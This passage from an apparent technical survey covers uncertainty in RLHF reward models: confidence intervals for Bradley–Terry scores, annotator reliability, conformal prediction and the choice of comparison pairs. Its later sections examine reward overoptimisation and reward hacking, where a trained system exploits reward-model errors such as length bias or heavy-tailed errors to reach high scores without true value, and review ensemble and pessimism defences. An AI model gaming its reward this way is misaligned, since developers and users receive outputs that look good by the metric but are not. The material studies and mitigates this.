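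They tested three versions of the Bradley–Terry model. Crowd-BT and their own method, BBQ, which estimate the quality of each rater, had error rates slightly below 1%. Bayes-BT, which treats all raters alike, had an error rate of about 0.1%, and they conclude that its intervals are too wide for testing differences.

The expected rate of 1% depends on how the two errors are related. If the scores must sum to zero, the errors are exact opposites and correct 99% intervals fail to overlap 1% of the time. If the errors are independent and equally large, correct intervals fail to overlap only about 3 times in 10,000. A low rate can therefore come from the overlap rule as well as from intervals that are too wide. The appendix also gives 3.29 as the number of standard errors in Crowd-BT's 99% intervals, but on the normal curve that is the value for 99.9%, and the value for 99% is 2.58. Crowd-BT's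 good result is therefore weak evidence that its standard errors are right.

Equal items are also the easiest case for an interval. Aczel and colleagues didn't test unequal items, so their results don't show how well the intervals work at a gap of 4.

BBQ's model of a careless rater has a large effect at such gaps. It assumes that a rater of quality $q$ judges properly with probability $q$ and otherwise picks at random:

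$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = q\,\sigma(g) + \frac{1-q}{2}$$

With $q = 0.9$, the better item can't win more than 95% of the time, however large the gap. One comparison provides 0.20 units of information at a gap of 0, compared with 0.25 from a perfect rater. At a gap of 4, it provides 0.004 instead of 0.018, so the same precision takes more than four times as many comparisons. The loss of information is proportionally larger at a gap of 4 because when the much better item loses, the result is more likely to be a random pick than a real judgment.

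Setting discrimination to 0.5 instead of 1 has the opposite effect at this gap. Limits on extreme scores therefore depend on whether careless raters choose at random or are less sensitive to quality, and comparisons between evenly matched responses can't distinguish the two.

### The confidence ellipsoid of a reward model

For a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features, uncertainty about the weights takes the form of a *confidence ellipsoid*. This is the set of all weights $\theta$ that are close enough to the estimate $\hat\theta$:

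$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H\,(\theta-\hat\theta) \le c^2$$

Here $H$ is the same information matrix as in the Bayesian linear head. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that many informative pairs cover and wide in the others. If the features of two replies differ by $z$, every weight vector in the ellipsoid gives a score gap within $c\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$ of the estimated gap.

The value of $c$ depends on how many gaps the analyst wants to limit at once. For a single gap chosen in advance, a $c$ of 1.96 gives 95% coverage. To cover every possible gap at once, $c$ must be 2.45 with two weights, 4.28 with ten and about 46 with 2,048. Intervals for one pair are therefore far too narrow to limit the largest error among all the replies a reward model might score.

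Without a prior or some other constraint, the ellipsoid is infinitely long in any direction of $\theta$ that doesn't affect gaps.

The matrix $H$ contains $p(1-p)$ for each pair, which itself depends on the unknown weights. With plenty of data, an analyst can use the fitted probabilities. Proofs that must hold for smaller samples usually assume a maximum gap $B$ instead, and give every pair the smallest information consistent with it:

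$$p(1-p) \ge \frac{1}{2+e^{B}+e^{-B}}$$

Suppose 400 pairs each differ by one unit in a single feature. If the analyst assumes the least possible information per pair and also the most possible noise in the choices, the standard error of the feature's weight is at most $(2+e^B+e^{-B})/(2\sqrt{400})$:

| Assumed maximum gap | Smallest information per pair | Worst-case standard error |
|---|---|---|
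| 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 1.42 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 10.1 |

The limit grows exponentially with $B$, the assumed maximum gap, even though the 400 choices stay the same. If most of the contests were close, the limit is much too wide. A smaller $B$ gives tighter limits, but they are wrong if some true gaps exceed $B$, and an unbroken run of wins can't rule that out.

### Annotators who differ

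*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives intervals for a linear reward model when some annotators are more reliable than others. The chance that an annotator prefers the first reply is $\sigma(\beta(x)\,g)$, where $g$ is the gap and $\beta(x)$ depends on known facts $x$ about the annotator, such as age or familiarity with language models. A negative $\beta$ describes someone who tends to prefer the worse reply.

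Their algorithm alternates between improving the reward weights with the reliabilities fixed and improving the reliabilities with the reward weights fixed. The resulting 95% interval for the score of a reply with features $\phi$ is

$$\hat{r} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\phi^\top S^2\phi}{n}}, \qquad S^2 = \left(I_{\theta\theta} - I_{\theta\gamma}\,I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1}\,I_{\gamma\theta}\right)^{-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and the $I$ terms are average information per comparison. $I_{\theta\theta}$ is the information about the reward weights, $I_{\gamma\gamma}$ is the information about the weights that determine reliability, and the other two describe how far the data confuse one set with the other. Subtracting the second term widens the interval to allow for that confusion.

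They checked the intervals by simulation, using a reward with three features and a reliability with two unknown weights. At four test points, coverage was 91.7% to 94.3% with 200 comparisons and 94.9% to 95.3% with 600. All four points had true scores between 0.07 and 0.42, so the simulation shows good coverage near the middle of the scale but did not test the ends.

Liu and colleagues then fitted the model to PRISM, a dataset of preferences from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. Processing produced 42,306 pairs, and they used 80% of them for training. The reward had 2,048 features, so there were about 17 training pairs per feature, compared with 67 to 200 in the simulations. The theory also treats the number of features as fixed while the number of comparisons grows. Coverage could therefore be noticeably below 95%, and nobody can check it directly because the true scores are unknown.

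Fitted reliability was 0.20 higher than the baseline group's for people who were somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.08 lower for people who were unsure whether they had ever used one.

For two replies to the same prompt, the variance of the gap between their scores should be computed from the difference in their features, as with the Bayesian linear head. Both scores use the same estimated weights, so their errors are related even if the replies are independent. Liu and colleagues instead add the variances of the two scores, because they treat replies from different language models as independent. Two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, and the reported interval for the gap ran from −1.138 to 1.183. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the correct interval would be less than half as wide.

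Liu and colleagues compared two language models, Zephyr and Dolly, on 805 prompts, counting a prompt as a tie if its interval contained zero. Zephyr's win rate was 50.4%, so it won only six more prompts than it lost. They use the comparison to illustrate their method and make no claim about which model is better. Narrower intervals would probably have turned some ties into wins or losses.

### Conformal intervals and rare cases

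*Conformal prediction* avoids assumptions about the link function and the features. In the simplest version, a developer sets aside some cases with known answers, measures the error of each prediction, and finds a margin that about 95% of those errors stay within. Adding and subtracting this margin from each new prediction gives intervals that contain the true answer at least 95% of the time on average, as long as the new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

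Nobody observes a true score, so the developer needs a substitute, such as the share of 20 annotators who prefer one reply to another. This works for moderate gaps in true score. But at a true gap of 4.2, all 20 annotators agree about 74% of the time, and a unanimous share corresponds to an infinite gap. The developer can still build intervals for win shares, but they provide little information about the size of the gap.

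Like a low calibration error, the guarantee applies only on average across all cases. If 2% of replies are in Welsh, the intervals can miss the true score for every Welsh reply and still contain it 95% of the time overall, as long as they contain it for 96.9% of the other replies. Using the same margin for every reply makes this failure more likely, because ordinary replies almost entirely determine the margin's size.

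A developer can calibrate Welsh replies separately to get a guarantee for them, but a 95% interval then needs at least 19 Welsh cases with known answers. With exactly 19, the margin is the largest of their errors. With fewer, the method can only return an interval that includes every possible value, so it gives no useful limit for any kind of reply too rare to appear 19 times.

### What makes a comparison informative

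More wins over the same weak rival will never set an upper limit on an unbeaten reply's score. After 20 wins in 20, another 20 straight wins would only raise the lower limit from 1.82 to 2.55. Suppose the developer instead compares the reply 20 times with an excellent one known to be 4 points above the original rival, and the excellent one loses 8 times. The tested reply's estimated gap from the original rival is then 3.59, with a 95% interval of about 2.70 to 4.49. The tested reply's losses make the upper limit possible, but this only works if someone has already measured how far the excellent reply is above the original rival.

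For a reward model, the choice of pairs affects every weight at once. A *D-optimal design* chooses pairs to make the determinant of $H$ as large as possible, which makes the volume of the confidence ellipsoid as small as possible. Adding one pair with feature difference $z$ multiplies the determinant by

$$1 + p(1-p)\,z^\top H^{-1}z$$

The first factor, $p(1-p)$, is largest for close contests. The second, $z^\top H^{-1}z$, is the current squared uncertainty about the gap, which is largest for unfamiliar feature differences. Returning to the four features from the linear head, one new pair would have these effects:

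| The new pair differs by one unit in | Existing entry in $H$ | Win probability | Increase in the determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 100.1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Verse | 1.1 | 50% | 23% |
| Being a play | 0.1 | 50% | 250% |
| Insults | 1.87 | 98% | 0.9% |

The criterion strongly favours rare features. It gives low priority to another insulting reply because annotators will almost certainly reject it, even though the weight for insults is quite uncertain.

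Two replies that differ only slightly in a feature show little about how much the feature matters, so making every contest as close as possible is not the best choice. If the replies differ by $x$ in the feature and its true weight is $w$, one comparison provides information $p(1-p)x^2$ about $w$, where $p$ is the probability that the better reply wins. This is largest when the gap $wx$ is about 2.4, which makes $p$ about 92%.

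If a full insult lowers the score by 4 points, a milder one that lowers it by 2.4 therefore provides 55% more information about the weight. A developer can do better still by balancing the insult with a strength, for example by comparing a polite reply with an insulting one that is 4 points clearer, so that people are equally likely to prefer either. Suppose each unit of clarity adds 1 point, with the standard error of 0.10 from the linear-head example. A hundred such comparisons would measure the insult's effect with a standard error of about 0.45, compared with 0.75 for a hundred direct comparisons. The method assumes that the effects of clarity and insults add up, which may not be true when people read insulting replies.

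### Bridging items

A ladder of intermediate items needs no balancing features, but the number of steps matters. Suppose the true gap is 4 and the budget is 100 comparisons. A direct contest gives a standard error of 0.75. With one item midway, each half of the gap gets 50 comparisons at a gap of 2:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{50 \times 0.105} + \frac{1}{50 \times 0.105}} \approx 0.62$$

More bridges don't help further at this distance:

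| Bridging items, evenly spaced | Gap at each step | Comparisons per step | Standard error of the whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33.3 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1 | 25 | 0.90 |

Each item added to the ladder makes the contests closer, but leaves fewer comparisons per step and adds another error to the total. For long ladders, the best step is about 2.4 points, the same as for a single feature. When the total gap is less than about 3.3 points, a direct contest is better than using a midway item.

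Bridges also make infinite estimates much less likely. At a gap of 4, the better reply has a 16% chance of winning all 100 direct comparisons. If those comparisons are instead split into two sets of 50, each comparing one of the replies with a midway item, the chance that either set is unanimous is about 0.4%.

How much an intermediate item helps depends on its position between the two ends, which the developer has to guess before measuring the gap. If it is 1 point from one end and 3 from the other, and each step still gets 50 comparisons, the standard error is 0.74, hardly better than with no intermediate item. The choice of link function matters less for comparisons across steps of 2 points than for direct comparisons across a gap of 4.

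### Letting results choose the next pair

The best pair to compare next depends on the unknown true scores, so many methods choose each comparison using the results so far. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this for judging school work, using a model that produces a full posterior distribution for the scores and ranks.

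One strategy is to compare the pair whose result is hardest to predict. Three new strategies use the *knowledge gradient*, which means estimating how much each possible result of a comparison would advance a goal, then choosing the pair with the largest expected gain. The goals were a more stable ranking, less uncertainty about ranks, and scores that are further apart relative to their uncertainty. Rerunning the whole model for every possible result would be slow, so Jayasinghe and colleagues use an approximate one-step update.

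In simulations with low to moderate noise, the strategy of comparing pairs with unpredictable results recovered the ranking best. At the highest noise levels, the strategy based on separating the scores gave better rankings. With moderate noise, replacing 30% of the results with random choices had little effect on ranking performance.

These results are about ranking the items, and the best strategy for ranking may be a poor one for measuring how far apart their scores are. Pairs whose outcome is hard to predict usually have close scores, so comparing them helps show which of two neighbours is better. With only these pairs, a large gap has to be estimated by adding up many small ones, and for a gap of 4 this gave a larger standard error than comparing the two items directly. A developer who wants to know how far an excellent reply is above an average one needs some pairs that are further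 apart.

Choosing pairs adaptively also complicates the limits. The likelihood is the same whether the pairs were chosen at random or based on earlier results, so a credible interval remains valid if its prior and model are right. The usual standard error is less reliable, because an adaptive schedule changes how estimates vary over repeated samples. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that their posterior still converges to the true scores as comparisons accumulate, provided the schedule sometimes picks a pair at random.

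The most common summary of precision in comparative judgement is *scale separation reliability*, the estimated share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{\text{variance of the scores} - \text{average squared error}}{\text{variance of the scores}}$$

Jayasinghe and colleagues report Tom Bramley's warning that adaptive comparative judgement artificially inflates reliability. The spread of scores that Hamilton and Tawn found in adaptively judged essays suggests how this happens. If the scores have a variance of 1.5 and an average squared error of 0.5, the reliability is 0.67. If the adaptive schedule doubles the standard deviation of the scores without changing the reported errors, the variance becomes 6 and the reliability rises to 0.92, even though the scores are less accurate.

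The evidence for the measure in general is better. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of 26 assessments in which it closely matched the agreement between two halves of a group of judges. They also cite an analysis of 101 datasets which suggested that about 10 comparisons per item are usually enough. But this is an average over all items, and the standard error for a single item depends on its opponents. It is about 0.63 after ten comparisons with equal opponents and about 1.5 after ten with opponents 3 points away.

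Jayasinghe and colleagues propose a similar measure, calculated from the posterior, which rose with ranking accuracy in their simulations. This measure still depends on the model that produced the scores. A more independent check is to have a second group of annotators judge randomly chosen pairs and see whether the adaptive scores predict their choices. The check needs enough pairs that include the rare or extreme items whose scores matter.

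## What happens when a system is trained towards the highest scores?

Rare and extreme cases matter most when a developer uses the scores to train a system, because training makes high-scoring replies more common. A reply can score highly because people would prefer it or because the reward model overrates it, and choosing the highest score favours both kinds of reply.

### Good responses and lucky errors

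Suppose a language model writes 100 responses to one prompt. Their true values follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model's errors independently follow the same curve. Each score is the true value plus the error, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal curve averages 2.51, so the highest score averages $2.51 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 3.55$. True values and errors vary equally, so each contributes half of this on average, and the true value of the highest-scoring response averages only 1.77.

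The errors average zero over all 100 responses but 1.77 for the winner, so even a reward model that is right on average overrates the responses it selects. If true values and errors are normal with mean 0 and variances $V_{\text{true}}$ and $V_{\text{error}}$, the expected true value at a score of $s$ is

$$E[\text{true value} \mid s] = \frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}}+V_{\text{error}}}\;s$$

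In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use this formula for the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. (They are a different group from the Gao and colleagues who studied confidence intervals.) If this form were the only problem, choosing from more responses would always raise the true value, though by less than the scores rise.

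Now suppose that a tenth of the responses are of an unusual kind, with equally good true values but errors with a standard deviation of 3:

| Responses to choose from | Winner's true value, all errors alike | Winner's true value, a tenth unusual | Chance that an unusual response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.91 | 26% |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.80 | over 99% |

When a tenth of the responses are unusual, the average winning score rises from 2.6 to 7.9 down the table while the true value falls. Large errors produce most of the highest scores, and only a tenth of an unusual response's score reflects true value. With 10,000 responses, the true value recovers to about 1.0, because nearly all the top candidates are then unusual and the better ones still tend to score slightly higher.

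A developer who knew the size of the errors could use the formula to halve the ordinary scores and divide the unusual ones by 10. The best of 100 would then have an average true value of about 1.75, almost as high as if all the errors were alike.

Errors on unusual responses can also be systematic. For example, a reward model trained only on short replies may keep adding points for length beyond the 500 words that people like best. Past that length, selecting more strongly for high scores produces longer replies with lower true value, and the true value does not recover. Gao and colleagues call failures outside the range of the training data *extremal Goodhart*.

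### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, who would have been too expensive for the many measurements needed. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores and checked the results with the gold model.

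They measured how far the system had moved from the original by the *KL divergence*, the average over the new system's responses of $\ln(\text{new probability}/\text{original probability})$. Keeping the best of $n$ responses gives a divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 3.6 for the best of 100. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{reinforcement learning}} = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

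The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls. For best of $n$, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and disappears at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If the gain peaked at $n = 100$, for example, it would disappear at about $n = 5$ million. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

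If random error were the only problem, the gold score could never fall, so the paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. More data helped too, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same data four times did not change the gold score, while four times as much new data raised it substantially. One would expect this if the errors came from missing comparisons rather than too little training.

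The same curve fits methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning curve had half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

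The latest measurements concern the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a model in which responses have independent normal true values with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the permitted divergence, they prove that

$$\text{gain in true value} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

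where $p$ is the share of all responses that would be suitable answers to a given prompt. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so the data can do no more than identify the best of those. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit only from $3.77\sigma$ to $5.16\sigma$.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels and used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted the peak gain with an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for $\sqrt{M}$ and 0.571 for $M$. But $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the evidence for slow growth is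 stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The advantage of $\sqrt{\ln M}$ was clearer for the two larger models.

The theory suggests allowing about 2.3 more units of divergence for each tenfold increase in comparisons, but it doesn't give a starting point, because $p$ is unknown in practice. The researchers found each peak by looking at the gold scores, which a developer doesn't have. They used no human labels and approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing responses instead of training a model.

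### When a divergence penalty fails

Developers usually maximise the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty (unrelated to the $\beta$ for annotator reliability). The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that without the penalty, a system may drift far from the original and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty's strength. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

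Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty for diverging from the original system can fail completely if the errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the size of the error grows. Some systems can then achieve arbitrarily high scores with no more true value than the original system.

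To see how, suppose the original model produces a response with an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A new system can raise the average score by at least 10 by giving a small share of its responses enormous errors and leaving the rest alone:

| Share of responses changed | Minimum error of each | Divergence, heavy-tailed errors | Divergence, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1.06 | 500 |
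| 1% | 1,000 | 0.15 | 5,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.02 | 50,000 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the KL divergence falls towards zero as the share of altered responses shrinks, so no fixed $\beta$ prevents the trick. In the last row, 999 responses in 1,000 are as good as before, and the average true value has hardly changed. If the errors are instead normal with a standard deviation of 1, the way to raise the average error by 10 with the least KL divergence is to shift the errors of all responses, which gives a divergence of 50. For light-tailed errors like these, Kwa and colleagues show that weakening the penalty lets the best system reach arbitrarily high true value.

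The example relies on scores having no upper limit. If the developer capped them at 20, changing 0.1% of responses could raise the average by only about 0.02. The example also requires training to find the responses, and those in the last row had a probability of one in a trillion under the original model. The result shows that such systems exist, but trial and error may never reach them.

Kwa and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring text and found that the tails of actual reward models were consistent with light-tailed error. They add that heavy tails are common in other fields and might appear in future sources of reward. Their finding is only moderately reassuring, because a search shows the shape of a tail only as far as the search reaches. Light tails also do not guarantee improvement at realistic amounts of selection. In the example with unusual responses,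 all the errors were light-tailed, yet the true value fell as the number of responses rose from 10 to 1,000. Light tails would not help much with an error that grows with length either, because that error is related to how good the reply is.

### Lowering uncertain scores

*Pessimism* means lowering a response's score by an amount that depends on how uncertain it is. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives a rule for how much. Let $p$ be the distribution of plausible rewards for one response, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. An imaginary adversary replaces $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$ but pays $\beta$ for each unit of divergence from $p$. The pessimistic score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

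$$\tilde r = \min_Q \left\{E_Q[r] + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\right\}$$

To find it, define $Q^*$ as the distribution proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which gives more weight to low rewards. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence shows that for any $Q$,

$$E_Q[r] + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\ln E_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

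A divergence is never negative, so the minimum is at $Q = Q^*$, and only the last term remains. If $p$ is normal, $E_p[e^{-r/\beta}] = \exp(-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/2\beta^2)$, which gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

With $\mu = 4$, $\sigma = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the score falls to 2. If $\sigma$ were 3, it would fall to −0.5.

Developers had already been using three rules for combining the scores of an ensemble: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance. All three follow from the general formula. As $\beta$ grows, the adversary can change less and less, and the result approaches the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, it approaches the minimum. The variance penalty is the normal case with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. Suppose that eight of ten reward models give a response 5 points and the other two give it 0, so the mean is 4 and the estimated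 variance is 4.44:

| $\beta$ | General formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −18.2 |

For small $\beta$, the variance penalty puts the score far below any that the ten models gave.

The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Its formula has no extra setting to tune only because it uses the same $\beta$ for the adversary and for the system's divergence from the original model, and the paper acknowledges that the two values can differ. Lowering uncertain scores is also a choice, made to guard against the worst case. A Bayesian argument in the same paper would instead raise them to $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

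The variance is also hard to estimate. With $K$ ensemble members, the estimate's relative error is about $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, or 71% for five members. A penalty that should be 2 points would typically be off by about 1.4. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 200 members.

### The dispute over ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) introduced the three rules for language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They point out that the mean isn't cautious, because one member that greatly overrates a response can raise the average enough for training to exploit it. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response. According to *A Unifying Lens*, their experiments showed that the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation.

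Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) also found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles help but don't solve the problem. Training towards one reward model could fail to improve the score from another model trained on the same data. Ensembles did better than single models, especially if their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But some exploits worked against every member because the members all made similar errors.

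The two papers disagree more about how often at least one member will be right than about the results. Taking the minimum and penalizing variance can both correct only the errors that members don't share. If ten members share an error of 1 point and have individual errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, taking the minimum lowers the score by only about 0.15 on average, and the variance penalty with $\beta = 1$ lowers it by about 0.005.

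Taking the minimum also requires centred scores. If one member scores every response to a prompt 3 points below the others, the minimum will nearly always be that member's score, and the ensemble will work like a single model. Another objection to ensembles is the computation they require, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues for estimates of uncertainty that require less.

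### Training experiments from 2026

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) changes how the reward model computes a score. Each response gets a list of features $\theta_k$, each feature has a weight $\Phi_k$, and the score is the sum of $\theta_k\Phi_k$. None of these numbers can be negative, and priors push most of them towards zero, so that the model relies less on incidental features such as length. The features and weights have probability distributions instead of fixed values, but the score includes no deduction for uncertainty.

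They tested the method on pairs in which the rejected reply was deliberately longer and better formatted. The new model's scores had a correlation of 0.123 with length, compared with 0.488 for an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. They also used both kinds of model to choose among up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, with a third reward model providing the gold-standard scores. As the number of responses grew, the ordinary model's scores kept rising while the gold scores of its choices fell behind. The new model's scores stayed closer to the gold scores.

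The evidence from actual training is weaker. Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter language models with reinforcement learning on 20,000 prompts and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 percentage points over the untrained models, but their averages for the untrained models don't match the individual benchmark results. Recalculated from those results, the gains are about 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two reading and trivia benchmarks account for 94% of the first gain, and one of them rose from 33% to 72%. Training on 20,000 prompts is unlikely to add that much knowledge, so the increase may partly reflect changes in how the model formats its answers.

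Two experts also compared 50 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written them. Together they preferred the trained model 51% of the time and the original 31%, with the rest ties. One expert clearly preferred the trained model, by 25 to 10, while the other was nearly even, at 26 to 21. Since the trained model was compared only with the original, the test doesn't show that the new reward model is better for training than an ordinary one.

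*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a training method that generates a group of responses to each prompt. The method subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. In the paper's example of four responses with an average score of 9, a repetitive, heavily formatted response scores 20 and gets an advantage of +1.66. A useful, brief response scores 8 and gets an advantage of −0.15, so training discourages it.

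Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, calibrated with a version of conformal prediction. From the width of the range they estimate a noise variance $v_i$, and they multiply each advantage by

$$\frac{V_{\text{signal}}}{V_{\text{signal}} + v_i}$$

where $V_{\text{signal}}$ is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance. They also divide by the square root of $V_{\text{signal}}$ instead of the full standard deviation.

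This weakens the influence of the suspicious response but doesn't fully fix the problem, because the method still subtracts the ordinary average. If the noise variance is 77 for the suspicious response and 1 for each of the others, the suspicious response's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.53. The useful response's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.20, so training discourages it slightly more than before.

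Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments only test how well it predicts existing ratings. On three datasets, they measured how well each method predicted the half of the ratings it was most certain about. Their method's $R^2$ was 0.543, 0.794 and 0.985, compared with 0.527, 0.770 and 0.955 for the best alternatives. This shows that the method is slightly better at identifying which scores to trust among ordinary responses. They leave broader tests of training to future work and acknowledge that calibration may fail once training produces different kinds of response.

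### The cost of caution

Uncertainty doesn't show whether a response is good or bad, so a penalty on it also suppresses good responses of unfamiliar kinds. For the Bayesian linear head, a reply written in verse had a standard error of 0.95 and one written as a play had 3.16. With $\beta = 1$, the pessimistic rule deducts 0.45 points for verse and 5.0 for a play. A play that people would choose over an ordinary reply 99% of the time, a gap of 4.6 points, would still score lower than that reply after the deduction. With the prior set to $\lambda = 0.001$ instead of 0.1, the deduction for a play would be 500 points.

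Even a correction that improves the average choice can make a very good response almost impossible to select. Dividing unusual scores by 10 gave the best average result when choosing from 100 responses. Suppose one of the unusual responses has a true value of 3, which only about one response in 740 exceeds. To beat a typical winner, it would need a score of about 17.5 before the division, which would require an error of +14.5, almost five standard deviations.

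A penalty for uncertainty barely lowers a wrong score when the reward model's heads agree on it. The three heads trained on unanimous choices agreed to within 0.02, so the pessimistic rule would deduct only 0.0002 points, however wrong their scores were. A developer who increases the penalty to catch such errors will suppress the plays and verse long before it noticeably lowers the scores of the overrated responses.

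New comparisons can correct both kinds of mistake. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of dividing training into $k$ rounds and retraining the reward model on fresh judgments before each one. If the constants $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score increases by $b\,d\ln k$, so four rounds give $1.39\,b\,d$ more than one. They expect the formula to fail when the rounds are very short. The system also has to keep producing some unfamiliar responses for annotators to judge, but a strong penalty would remove those from the comparisons as well.
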